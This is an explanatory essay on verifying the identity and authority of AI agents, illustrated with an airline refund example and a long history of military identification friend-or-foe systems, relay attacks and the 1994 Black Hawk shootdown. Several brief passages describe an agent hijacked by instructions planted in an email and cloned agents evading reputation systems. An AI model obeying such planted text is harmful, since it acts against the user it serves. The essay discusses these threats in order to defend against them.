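# Authenticating the Identity and Authority of Autonomous AI Agents

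## What it means to verify an AI agent's identity and authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, websites or other programs. People use agents to shop, book travel, write code and deal with other agents. Every request from an agent carries an explicit or implied claim that someone authorized it, and verifying the agent means checking that claim before relying on it. Kalyanasundaram (2026), in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, frames the question as "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits". Most techniques for answering it come from older computer security, but engineers have not settled how to apply them to agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the problem came up repeatedly at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task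 Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

### An assistant asks an airline for a refund

Suppose an airline's customer service desk receives a message from an assistant. The message gives a customer's name and booking code, asks the airline to cancel the booking, and asks for the refund to go to a card. Before paying, the airline would want to know that:

1. the sender is an AI agent, and not the customer herself;
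2. a particular company or person runs it (the agent's operator);
3. it acts for this customer (its principal);
4. the customer allowed this action, including the payment to that card;
5. the instruction is still the customer's own, and nobody altered or planted it along the way.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give a shorter list in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They write that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific actions. The list has no separate entry for the operator. It also omits whether the instruction is still the user's own, so an agent hijacked by text that a stranger planted could pass all three checks.

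Each of the field's basic terms names a different check on the airline's message, and the message can pass one check but fail the next.

Identification specifies the agent, company or person that a message supposedly comes from. The assistant's message does this by naming a well-known travel app, but any forger can name the same app. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that when a request between programs includes an AI system's name, an attacker can copy that name.

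Authentication tests the claim. A standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines it as a process that lets a system "check with certainty the identification of a party". If the app company has signed the message and the signature is valid, the airline knows whose software it is talking to. It still has to decide what that software may do, which is authorization. Its rules may let outside software look up flights but not cancel them. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity layer being built for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

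Even if the airline lets this company's assistants cancel bookings, delegation can still fail. Delegation passes part of a principal's authority to an agent under stated limits, and this customer may have asked the assistant only to watch for cheaper fares. If she did ask it to cancel, the airline may still lack attestation, which is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running. Without it, the airline cannot tell the app she chose from a modified copy on somebody else's computer. Even the genuine app, on the right machine, may have taken the order to cancel from an email that a stranger sent her. Detecting that requires provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way.

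"Permission" is a loose term, and the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) divides it into authority, permission, grant and approval. Authority is the full range of resources a principal may access and effects she may produce. The airline's customer can change her seat, cancel, collect refunds and spend her miles. A permission is one unit of policy that allows one specific operation, such as cancelling this booking. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent under conditions. The agent may cancel, for example, only if the fare is refundable and only before Friday. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The customer gives one when she taps yes after the assistant asks whether the refund may go to a new card.

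Zhou and Zhang add that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. An agent allowed to read a document may have no right to send it to anyone, and an agent allowed to cancel a booking may have no right to redirect the money. The reliability of a limit also depends on who enforces it. South and colleagues contrast two ways for an agent to make purchases. It can hold a credit card number and a written instruction to respect a budget, or it can buy through a booking service that stores the card and enforces the spending limit. In the first arrangement, the limit holds only if the agent follows the instruction.

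### Keys, signatures, one-time values and certificates

Much of the checking uses pairs of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message is the number 4. To sign, the assistant's software raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The airline raises this signature to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The result is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. To find the private key, a forger has to factor 33 into 3 times 11. This is easy for 33 but far harder for the numbers in real keys, which have several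 hundred digits. Real systems also reduce each message to a fixed-length number before signing, and changing a single letter of the message changes that number.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not when they signed it. A thief who records a signed cancellation could therefore send it again after the customer has rebooked, which is called a replay attack. The usual remedy is for the airline to send a new random number, which the assistant signs together with the request. The airline refuses any number it has seen before. This method is called challenge-response, and military aircraft have long answered coded radio questions in a similar way.

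Airlines already do something similar with people. A travel agent writing for Travelers United, a consumer group, reports that some very busy clients have handed over their passwords and security questions. But United Airlines sends a verification message, valid for five minutes, only to the traveler's registered phone number or email address. This stops a travel agent who has only the password, but the airline cannot distinguish the traveler from an agent to whom the traveler has forwarded the message.

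A signature also doesn't identify who holds the key that made it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party the verifier trusts, that ties a public key to a named holder. (Microsoft's *Glossary* describes it as binding the public key to whoever holds the matching private key.) The airline then depends on the issuer having checked the name properly and on the holder not having lost the key.

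Not every agent needs the strongest of these tools. Kalyanasundaram proposes several levels of authentication, starting with a simple shared secret, which is acceptable for low-risk agents in controlled environments. The next level uses certificates on both sides of the connection. Above that, the agent signs its requests with a private key, so no secret crosses the network. For the riskiest actions, he adds another step, often confirmation by a human.

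### Why agents are harder to identify than people or fixed programs

An AI agent has no face to check against a passport photograph, and its operator can copy it like any other file. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that many instances of one model can run at once, and that only tying an instance to particular hardware can enforce its uniqueness. If a copy includes the private key, its signatures are as valid as the original's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how swarms of cloned agents, or agents whose operator has secretly swapped the model, could manipulate markets and evade reputation systems.

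One model also serves many principals at once, so knowing which model wrote the message gives the airline almost no information about whose booking the sender may view or change.

An agent also chooses how to reach its goal. A travel agency's nightly repricing script calls only the functions its programmers wrote into it, so the airline can grant it those functions and no others. An agent told to get a customer out of a trip as cheaply as possible might cancel, move the flight to another date or apply for a medical waiver, and it may not decide until it has read the fare rules. The first difficulty Zhou and Zhang identify is that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates, and permission for one way of reaching a goal does not necessarily cover another. Delays add to the problem, because the customer may change their mind while a cancellation is still waiting in a queue.

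In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how an organization can give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what those are. Their proposed project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, like the one the airline is dealing with, to possible later work.

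Researchers disagree about how much new technology this requires. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must start from first principles, because extending the identity systems built for humans won't be enough. Kalyanasundaram would extend the standards that industry has spent twenty years strengthening, and South and colleagues think that delegating to an agent need not differ much from letting an app read one's calendar. Extending the old standards seems better for one assistant acting for one customer. Otsuka and colleagues grant that OAuth 2.0, the main standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, handles a single step of delegation well. Their doubts are more persuasive where agents pass work on to further agents, or where the verifier wants to know what an agent will do next, which no credential, old or new, can establish.

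### The model, the instance, the operator and the principal

"Which agent is this?" has at least four answers, and a credential for one of them is easily mistaken for a credential for another.

| Identity | What it picks out | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained artifact: its weights (the numbers fixed by training), design and training history | The language model behind the assistant |
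| Running instance | One execution of the software, with its own instructions, tools and credentials | The process that sent this message |
| Operator | The company or person that runs the instance | The travel app's company |
| Principal | The person or organization on whose behalf the instance acts | The customer |

These often vary independently. When the app company switches to a newer model, the operator and the principal stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks model developers to signal material changes, so that a new attestation follows. When the customer uses one assistant to watch fares and another to cancel, the two instances share a principal, and an ordinary customer account does not distinguish between them.

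Otsuka and colleagues use a slightly different division. They split the running instance into a configuration (its standing instructions and tools) and a process, since one configuration may run as thousands of processes. They note that an attested credential for a process authenticates that process but does not guarantee what it will do next.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that, beyond an agent's name, a verifier should know which specific instance acted and what properties that system has. South and colleagues show why with a hypothetical physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a full physician and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end.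 The portal had no way to detect that the agent could not process video.

Legal scholars face a harder version of the puzzle. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, considers whether to count agents by model, by instance or by shared goals. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, though observers have to infer these from behavior. An airline can pay a refund without settling how to count agents, but it needs someone to be responsible for mistakes. Kalyanasundaram therefore wants every agent to have a liable owner as well as a unique identity.

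Only 21.9% of organizations currently treat agents as independent parties with their own identities, according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that any program holding them can present. Other agents work inside a user's login session. Kalyanasundaram observes that the agent then has all of the user's permissions, and no one can tell its actions from the user's in the logs.

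### Accepting an impostor and rejecting a legitimate party

Any check can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting a party that is what it claims to be. South and colleagues illustrate both failures with a hospital's agent that sends claims to an insurer's agent. If neither agent can authenticate the other, a malicious agent might pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent might refuse valid claims because it doubts where they came from.

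Making a given check stricter usually trades one error for the other, so the right setting depends on what each costs. Suppose that one refund request in a thousand comes from a thief, that paying a thief costs the airline $600, and that turning away a real customer's assistant costs $15 in calls to the help line. A check that stops every thief but rejects 5% of honest requests costs about $750 per thousand requests and saves $600. At $6,000 a refund, the same check is a bargain. (The sum flatters the lax airline, since thieves would soon find an unguarded desk.)

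United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), issued on November 11, announced steps to keep unauthorized personal agents off the airline's own platforms and out of bookings through travel agencies. The company cited exposed account credentials, unintended purchases and use of miles, and federal rules that require a human to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. These risks are real, particularly because an agent needs a customer's personal and payment details to book at all, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* notes. But the policy also turns away agents whose principals have authorized them, and Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that its broad wording could catch tools that search for seats bookable with miles.

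An airline that bans AI assistants still has to identify them. It can easily refuse an assistant that announces itself, but one that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer unless the airline can detect the automation some other way. A ban may therefore mainly exclude the agents that are open about what they are.

If an airline refuses a customer's assistant, the customer can usually cancel the booking herself. An air defense crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft that it wrongly rejects, or be attacked by a hostile one that it wrongly accepts.

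## How military aircraft prove they are friendly

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the military system by which aircraft answer coded radio questions to show that they are friendly. A radar station, ship or fighter sends the question with a device called an interrogator, and a radio set on the aircraft, called a transponder, answers automatically. Like the airline's refund desk, an air defense crew has to judge a party it cannot see from the messages that come back. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1930s, and IFF has a long record of attacks and repairs because enemies tried hard to break each solution.

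### Barking Creek and the first transponders

Early radar showed that an aircraft was there but not whose it was. On September 6, 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, a searchlight crew on the Essex coast heard an unidentified aircraft above thick fog. (Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's fighters, said in 1954 that it had been a Dutch civilian aircraft.) Twelve Hurricane fighters took off to investigate. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) traces what followed to a radar station at Canewdon that faced the sea. The electronic block meant to suppress echoes from behind the station had failed, so the Hurricanes inland appeared on the screens as raiders coming from the east. Controllers sent up more fighters, which appeared as more raiders, until 116 British aircraft had taken off that morning. Two Spitfire pilots then attacked two Hurricanes, killing one pilot and forcing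 the other to crash-land.

IFF transponders were behind schedule, and the fighters relied on a stopgap called pipsqueak. For fourteen seconds in every minute, it took over a pilot's voice radio and sent a signal that ground stations could locate. The Spitfires' flight commander later testified that he had cancelled his order to attack, but his pilots never heard the cancellation. Black suggests that pipsqueak cut him off, but it is not known whether his aircraft carried the device. Even if it did, a brief order given at a random moment had only about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with the signal.

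Engineers had already tried simpler ideas. In 1937 the British ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off with a cam, which made the radar echo strengthen and weaken in a known rhythm. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, this worked well for single aircraft, but the unsynchronized rhythms of a group would have been jumbled together. In 1939 the US Navy put rotating rods on a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied them.

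A transponder sends its own signal instead of changing the radar echo. The British Mark I, of which only about 50 experimental sets existed, picked up a radar pulse and sent it back stronger, so a friendly aircraft made a bigger mark on the screen. It worked with only one type of radar. Mark II, in wide use by the end of 1940, swept through several frequency bands to respond to more types, but new radars kept arriving on new frequencies. Mark III, which began to replace it in 1942, used its own frequency band instead of responding to radar pulses, so each radar station needed a separate interrogator to trigger it.

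The changeover was slow, which mattered because such a system is of little use until nearly everyone carries it. Over about a month around the Allied landings in Italy in September 1943, the British cruiser HMS Delhi encountered five versions of IFF, as well as many friendly aircraft that showed none.

Mark III also contained no secret, so anyone with a suitable radio could trigger it or imitate it. The German equivalent, the FuG 25a, replied with a ten-part Morse pattern, which the radar operator listened for in his headphones. Ground crews set the pattern with mechanical keys and changed it every day, so an Allied aircraft without the day's keys could not easily fake it. But the FuG 25a could not check who was triggering it, and it was so complicated that it often failed, which led anti-aircraft crews to distrust it.

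A captured or shared set creates a longer-lasting problem. The Allies had supplied 500 Mark III units to the Soviet Union during World War II, so in May 1951, during the Korean War, the US Far East Air Forces ordered its units not to assume that an aircraft showing Mark III was friendly. The order protected them against Soviet copies, but it also meant that any ally still using Mark III could no longer rely on it to prove it was friendly.

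By then the United States was introducing Mark X. It used one frequency for questions and another for replies, so one aircraft's reply could not set off another's transponder. Each question consisted of two pulses, and the gap between them (3, 5 or 8 millionths of a second) selected one of three kinds of reply, called modes. A later addition gave the reply twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse. The resulting 4,096 codes made it possible to tell individual aircraft apart. Civil air traffic control adopted the same system. It was weak for military use because the codes were unencrypted and the transponder answered anyone who sent two correctly spaced pulses.

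### Challenge-response in Mark XII

In 1954 the United States began work on an encrypted mode, which became Mode 4 of the Mark XII system. It uses challenge-response, as the airline does when it sends the assistant a random number to sign. In *Protocols*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson suggests that IFF was probably the first use of challenge-response.

Write {X}K for a message X encrypted with the key K. The defender is D, the unknown aircraft is B, and N is a number that the defender has never used before. The basic exchange has two messages:

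```
D → B:  N
B → D:  {N}K
```

1. The defender picks N and transmits it toward the aircraft.
2. The aircraft's transponder encrypts N with K, a secret key that friendly forces share, and sends back the result.
3. The defender encrypts N with its own copy of K. If the two results match, it marks the aircraft as friendly.
4. The defender never uses N again, which prevents replay.

Unlike the airline's digital signatures, this exchange uses the same secret key to answer and to check. That keeps the messages short, but anyone who captures a working device can produce valid answers until the key changes. A correct answer also shows only that some member of the group replied, not which one.

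In Mode 4, the question consists of four pulses for timing and then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The reply is three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. If the delay depends on the key and the question, an enemy guessing at random would be right once in 16 tries, so the defender has to ask several times. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about one in a trillion. Anderson gives 250 questions a second as a typical rate, so ten questions take 40 milliseconds.

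### Relaying the challenge to a genuine aircraft

An enemy who cannot compute the answer may still be able to get it from someone who can. Anderson tells a story that he heard from a South African Air Force officer. In the late 1980s, South Africa was fighting in northern Namibia and southern Angola against forces that included Cuban pilots flying Soviet-built MiGs. Several MiGs waited in southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking a target there. They then flew openly into the South African defenses. When the defenses challenged them, the MiGs passed the challenge by radio to Angolan batteries on the ground, which transmitted it at one of the bombers. The bomber's transponder answered correctly, and the answer went back along the same route. With M for the MiG and A for the Angolan battery:

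```
D → M:  N
M → A:  N
A → B:  N
B → A:  {N}K
A → M:  {N}K
M → D:  {N}K
```

After Anderson published the story, a former officer of the South African Communications Security Agency disputed it, saying that the country's IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Either claim, if true, would rule out the story as told, because an unencrypted reply doesn't need to be relayed and a transponder that is off doesn't reply. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The Angolan story is still useful as an illustration, but it may not have happened.

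Thieves do use this attack on cars with keyless entry. One device near the front door picks up the signal from a key in the hall, and another beside the car passes it on. Vehicle thefts in Britain rose by 56% in 2017, though Anderson cautions that about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved plugging a device into the car instead. Fraudsters use the same attack on banks. A fake website prompts the customer to log in, opens a session with the real bank at the same time, passes the bank's challenge to the customer and returns the customer's answer to the bank.

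Mark XII makes relaying harder by checking the direction of the reply and its time of flight. The interrogator's antenna points at the target, so a reply from elsewhere does not count. A relayed reply also arrives late because the signals travel farther. Suppose a MiG is 50 miles from the defenses and the genuine bomber is 150 miles beyond it. The challenge and a direct reply travel 100 miles in all, which takes about 0.54 milliseconds, plus any delay the transponder adds. Relaying both through the MiG adds 300 miles, or at least 1.6 milliseconds. The timing check becomes less effective as the genuine aircraft gets closer to the intruder, because the detour gets shorter.

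Newer car keys measure distance by radio for the same reason, to within 10 centimeters. A bank's or airline's website can't do this, because a genuine customer may be on another continent and the internet adds its own delays. Anderson's banks instead tie the answer to the transaction. To add a new payee, he has to compute a code from just the last four digits of the payee's account number, because customers make mistakes when they type more.

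### Reflecting the challenge off a wingman

Two parties that both ask and answer create another opening. Suppose that an air force takes the challenge units from its anti-aircraft guns and installs them in its fighters, which already carry transponders. A fighter F challenges an enemy bomber E. The bomber sends the same challenge to the fighter's wingman W, whose transponder treats it as a normal question:

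```
F → E:  N
E → W:  N
W → E:  {N}K
E → F:  {N}K
```

The fighter has received a correct answer, but its own side computed it. The fix is to encrypt the answering aircraft's name with the reply, so the wingman sends {W, N}K. The enemy cannot replace the name without the key, and the fighter's crew can see that the answer came from their wingman. The fighter's equipment must also recognize its own challenges, or the enemy can send one back and have the fighter answer it.

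Names would not have been enough in the Angolan story, because the defenders would have received a valid answer in the name of one of their own bombers, which they might well have been expecting home. A name helps only if the defender knows from another source that the named aircraft is somewhere else.

### What a correct reply proves

Anderson gives a small example of how little the cryptography alone proves. A defender sends N and receives {N}K within 20 milliseconds. Radio waves travel a little under 3,730 miles in that time, so allowing for the round trip, whoever computed the answer is at most about 1,865 miles away, which Anderson rounds to 2,000.

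So far the defender knows only that something within 2,000 miles has the key. It might be the defender's own equipment, as in the reflection attack. If the defender can rule that out, someone else with the key is within range. To conclude that this is the aircraft with call sign B, the defender needs a reply that includes the call sign, {B, N}K. The defender also has to assume that every copy of the key is in secure equipment that works correctly.

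Twenty milliseconds is far too loose to match a reply to one mark on a radar screen. With timing accurate to a millionth of a second, the defender could place the source to within about 150 meters if it knew exactly how long the transponder took to answer. But even a perfect match doesn't show who is flying the aircraft or what they intend to do. A stolen bomber with a working transponder would pass the check, as would a hijacked AI agent with a valid key.

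### False challenges and the off switch

A transponder can also endanger the aircraft that carries it, because an enemy can trigger its reply and track the aircraft from farther away than with ordinary radar. A radar echo weakens on the trip out and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A transponder sends its reply at full power, so the reply weakens only on the return trip and falls with the square of distance. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth but the reply only to a quarter. In January 1944, decrypted German messages revealed that German operators were tracking Allied bombers at twice the normal radar range by interrogating their IFF sets.

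Crews had orders to switch IFF off over enemy territory, but a formation might contain hundreds of bombers, and one crew that forgot could give them all away. Anderson reports that some experts wanted to abandon IFF altogether. Over Germany, IFF reduced an aircraft's risk of being shot down by its own side but increased the greater risk of being shot down by the enemy.

Britain did the same to Germany. In 1944, British Mosquito fighters began carrying a device called Perfectos, which triggered the FuG 25a and showed the direction and distance of the German night fighter that answered. When losses rose, German commanders told crews to leave the set off until they neared their bases. Tired pilots sometimes forgot to turn it back on, and German anti-aircraft guns shot some of them down.

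The fix is to authenticate the challenge as well as the reply. A Mode 4 transponder checks the encrypted part of each challenge and ignores any that fail. An enemy can still record a genuine challenge and transmit it later. The defender knows that its own N is fresh, but the transponder contributes no number of its own, so it cannot distinguish a new challenge from a recording. Signed payment approvals have a similar problem. The only protection is to make old challenges expire quickly, but Mode 4 codes changed just once a day.

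Because of this risk, several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment, they had turned off their Mark XII sets in Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Others reported doing so more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. Keys also burdened ground crews, who had to collect them in printed form, guard them and set them mechanically. Some Army air defense units in Europe complained that this work stifled their training. The Office suspected that some of the trouble came from poor motivation, since the keys had only a low classification.

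A planned successor, Mark XV, would have changed its codes about once a second and resisted jamming. The Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990 because it was complex and expensive. The armed forces needed at least 17,000 sets and could not have afforded one for every vehicle, so some vehicles would have gone without, leaving the same gap that HMS Delhi had met in 1943.

### Mode 5 and its test record

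The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a replacement for Mode 4 in 1995, and NATO adopted the resulting standard, Mode 5, in 2002. According to European Security & Defence, a defense magazine, Mode 5's codes depend on the time of day and change every few seconds, so a recorded question soon becomes useless. Mode 5 can also send the aircraft's satellite position in encrypted form. That should make relaying harder, because an intruder that relayed a distant bomber's answer would send the bomber's position instead of its own. Aircraft needed new equipment to use Mode 5, and NATO did not withdraw its certification of Mode 4 until June 30, 2020.

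Two other features come from long experience with IFF in combat. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report for 2014 by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, describes both.

The first is lethal interrogation, a special question that a weapons crew sends just before firing as a final attempt to get a valid reply. The target's transponder answers even when the pilot has set it to standby. A pilot worried about being tracked can therefore leave ordinary interrogations unanswered and still have this last protection against friendly fire. It works only if the enemy cannot send a valid lethal interrogation and the aircraft's transponder is working and has power.

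The other feature, random reply delay, keeps replies from aircraft flying close together from overlapping. A Mark X reply lasted about 20 millionths of a second. If two aircraft were in the same radar beam and their distances from the radar differed by less than about 3 kilometers, the second reply began to arrive before the first had ended. Mode 5 transponders wait for varying times before replying, which makes closely spaced aircraft easier to tell apart on the screen. An interrogator that uses timing to measure distance then needs the length of each delay so that it can subtract it.

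The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had no joint program for Mode 5. In 2006 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, warned that equipment from so many programs and vendors might not work together and might fail to prevent friendly fire. In tests described in DOT&E's 2009 report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the system showed false targets and confused one aircraft's track with another's. It was also less reliable than required.

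The Navy ran a larger test in October and November 2011. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* for 2012 reports that Mode 5 was a significant improvement over Mode 4 and that the individual components met their requirements. But bad weather cut the test short, so the office could not fully judge how the system would perform in realistic conditions. Batteries ran down quickly, the protection against tampering went off too easily, and crews struggled to load keys. Most seriously, faults in connecting Mode 5 to Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air defense system, could have led to wrong decisions about whether to fire.

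A two-week joint exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013 went better. American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* for 2013 reports that preliminary results showed no new deficiencies in Mode 5 itself. The final assessment confirmed that sets in several types of fighter, helicopter and radar worked together. It also found that Aegis and Patriot, the Army's surface-to-air missile system, could not yet make full use of lethal interrogation, which is meant for missile crews. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over the military's shared data network because they had not all adopted the same version of its message standard. Aegis missed the start of the exercise because the published instructions for switching on its interrogator were wrong.

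These tests took place while the equipment was entering service, and the Navy later corrected the Aegis instructions. Most of the recorded faults were in the batteries, key loading, weapons software, network and manual, and stronger encryption would not have fixed any of them.

### Why silence does not identify an enemy

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly if the keys are secure and the defender has guarded against relays and reflections. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that lack of response "is not positive evidence that it is an enemy." The aircraft may be neutral or civilian, it may belong to an ally without the right equipment, or its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key. Similarly, a request from an AI agent that arrives without a credential may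 come from an impostor or from an honest agent whose operator has never adopted the scheme.

The more one side controls the air, the less it can infer from a missing reply, because more of the aircraft around it are friendly. Suppose that 98 of 100 aircraft are friendly, two are hostile, and 5% of the friendly ones fail to answer. About five friendly aircraft and two hostile ones will then be silent, so a crew that fires at every silent aircraft will hit a friendly one about five times out of seven. If half of the aircraft were hostile, two or three friendly aircraft and 50 hostile ones would be silent.

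A crew needs other evidence to identify an enemy. Long-range radar may have tracked the aircraft since it took off from an enemy airfield, or the radar echo may show the characteristic flicker of a particular jet engine. Neither is certain, because radar can lose track of an aircraft behind mountains, and opposing sides can fly the same aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting against it.

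Commanders therefore have to decide in advance how crews should treat an unknown aircraft. In wartime, the US Navy assumes that any aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat, because a single attacker that gets through could disable the ship. Interceptors defending a wide area instead hold fire until they have positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because other defenses behind them will have another chance to stop any enemy they let pass.

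## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: friendly helicopters with a wrong code

When an aircraft does not answer IFF, pilots often have to confirm its identity visually before they fire. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq got no consistent reply from two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. Each fighter flew past them once. The lead pilot mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew, and the fighters shot both down. All 26 people aboard died, including British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives.

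Both pairs of aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Iraq's Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, and each day its fighters searched this no-fly zone before other aircraft went in. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, monitored the zone from over Turkey. The weather that morning was clear.

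### Ten minutes in the no-fly zone

The Black Hawks crossed into the zone about an hour before the fighters, on their way to an Army headquarters at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. The AWACS crew spoke to them by radio and, according to The Virginian-Pilot, established that at least two of their IFF channels were working. One was Mode I, a general signal with 32 possible codes. The helicopters were sending code 42, which was correct over Turkey, but they should have switched to 52 inside the zone. Nobody on the AWACS told them, although the crew had programmed a supervisor's screen to show an H, for helicopter, whenever the AWACS picked up the Black Hawks' code 42.

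After half an hour on the ground, the Black Hawks reported that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep in the zone. The controller who took the call did not know which town this meant and did not look it up, as Leveson, Allen and Storey (2002) recount in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The helicopters then flew into a mountain valley and their signals faded. An officer placed an arrow on the supervisor's screen at their last known position. The supervisor did not respond, and after sixty seconds the arrow disappeared.

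Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) reproduces the official timeline of what followed:

| Minutes before the missiles hit | In the fighters | On the AWACS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The F-15s enter the zone | The helicopters' signals have faded |
| 9 | | A controller removes the last helicopter symbol |
| 8 | The lead pilot reports a radar contact 40 nautical miles away | A controller answers "clean there", meaning that he has no contact |
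| 7 | | Friendly IFF signals begin to return |
| 5 | The lead pilot reports the contact again, at 20 nautical miles | The H is back on the supervisor's screen; a controller answers "hits there" |
| 4 | | The IFF signals become continuous |
| 2 | The lead pilot sees a helicopter | The fighters and helicopters are too close together on the screens to tell apart |

"Hits there" meant only that the controller had a radar contact too. For a friendly aircraft he would have said "paint there".

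Meanwhile the lead pilot was interrogating the helicopters himself. He got no valid reply in Mode I. He then tried Mode IV, the encrypted challenge-response, and saw the friendly symbol for about a second, then nothing for four or five seconds. He tried both modes again and got nothing, and the wingman got nothing on his one attempt in Mode IV.

The rules of engagement now required the pilots to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot flew past them at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side and 300 feet above. He was trying to keep his wings clear of the mountains while he talked on the radio and pulled out a guide to helicopter silhouettes. By his own account, he got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them look more like Hinds with weapons on their wings, and none of the pilots' training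 pictures had shown a Black Hawk with these tanks. Each helicopter also had six American flags on it, but when test pilots repeated the pass for the investigators, they could not identify the Black Hawks or see a single flag.

The lead pilot reported two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot checked Mode I once more, again got no reply, and each fighter fired one missile.

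### The dispute over the missing reply

The president of the Air Force's accident board, a major general, concluded that the wrong code was why the fighters had received no Mode I reply. He did not blame it for the whole accident. His opinion, which GAO (the General Accounting Office, an investigative arm of Congress) later reprinted, describes a chain of events from unclear guidance at headquarters to the mistaken identification in the air. For the failure of Mode IV he could establish no cause. He listed five possibilities:

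- the pilots selected the wrong mode;
- the fighters' interrogators processed the replies incorrectly;
- the helicopters' transponders held the wrong Mode IV codes;
- the two helicopters' replies garbled each other;
- the mountains blocked the signals.

The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the third, because nothing in the board's report supported it.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) calls the accident board president's conclusion about Mode I erroneous. The lead pilot had described four interrogations to the board. An Air Force task force found that, with the settings he described, two of them should have displayed any reply in Mode I or Mode II (which identifies an individual aircraft), whatever its code. During the later of these two interrogations, the AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters in both modes. The wrong code should therefore not have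 kept the fighter's display blank, but Air Force analysts could not determine why it was blank.

Equipment tests were inconclusive. The lead fighter's interrogator worked, but the wingman's could not display Mode IV signals from a test set, although pilots who flew the same aircraft just before and after the shootdown reported no trouble with that mode. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other transponder had been switched on, but laboratory tests could not determine whether it had been fully working.

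GAO's argument is persuasive if the lead pilot remembered his settings correctly, but his account of the Mode IV reply changed. On the day of the shootdown, he reported a positive reply. Nine days later, he told the board that it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly. If he was also wrong about his settings, the code could still explain the lack of a reply in Mode I, but not in Mode IV, which used separate codes.

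The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode II codes, and the operation's standing orders named Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft in the zone. But before takeoff, the lead pilot had told his wingman that they would use Modes I and IV. Their plan therefore included Mode I, for which the Black Hawks had the wrong code, and left out Mode II.

### Leveson's account of the separate systems

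Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control and rejects the search for a single root cause. An organization's rules, equipment and supervisors are supposed to keep its work within safe limits, and the investigator asks at each level why they did not. In this case the Army ran the helicopters, the Air Force ran nearly everything else, and the two chains of command met only near the top.

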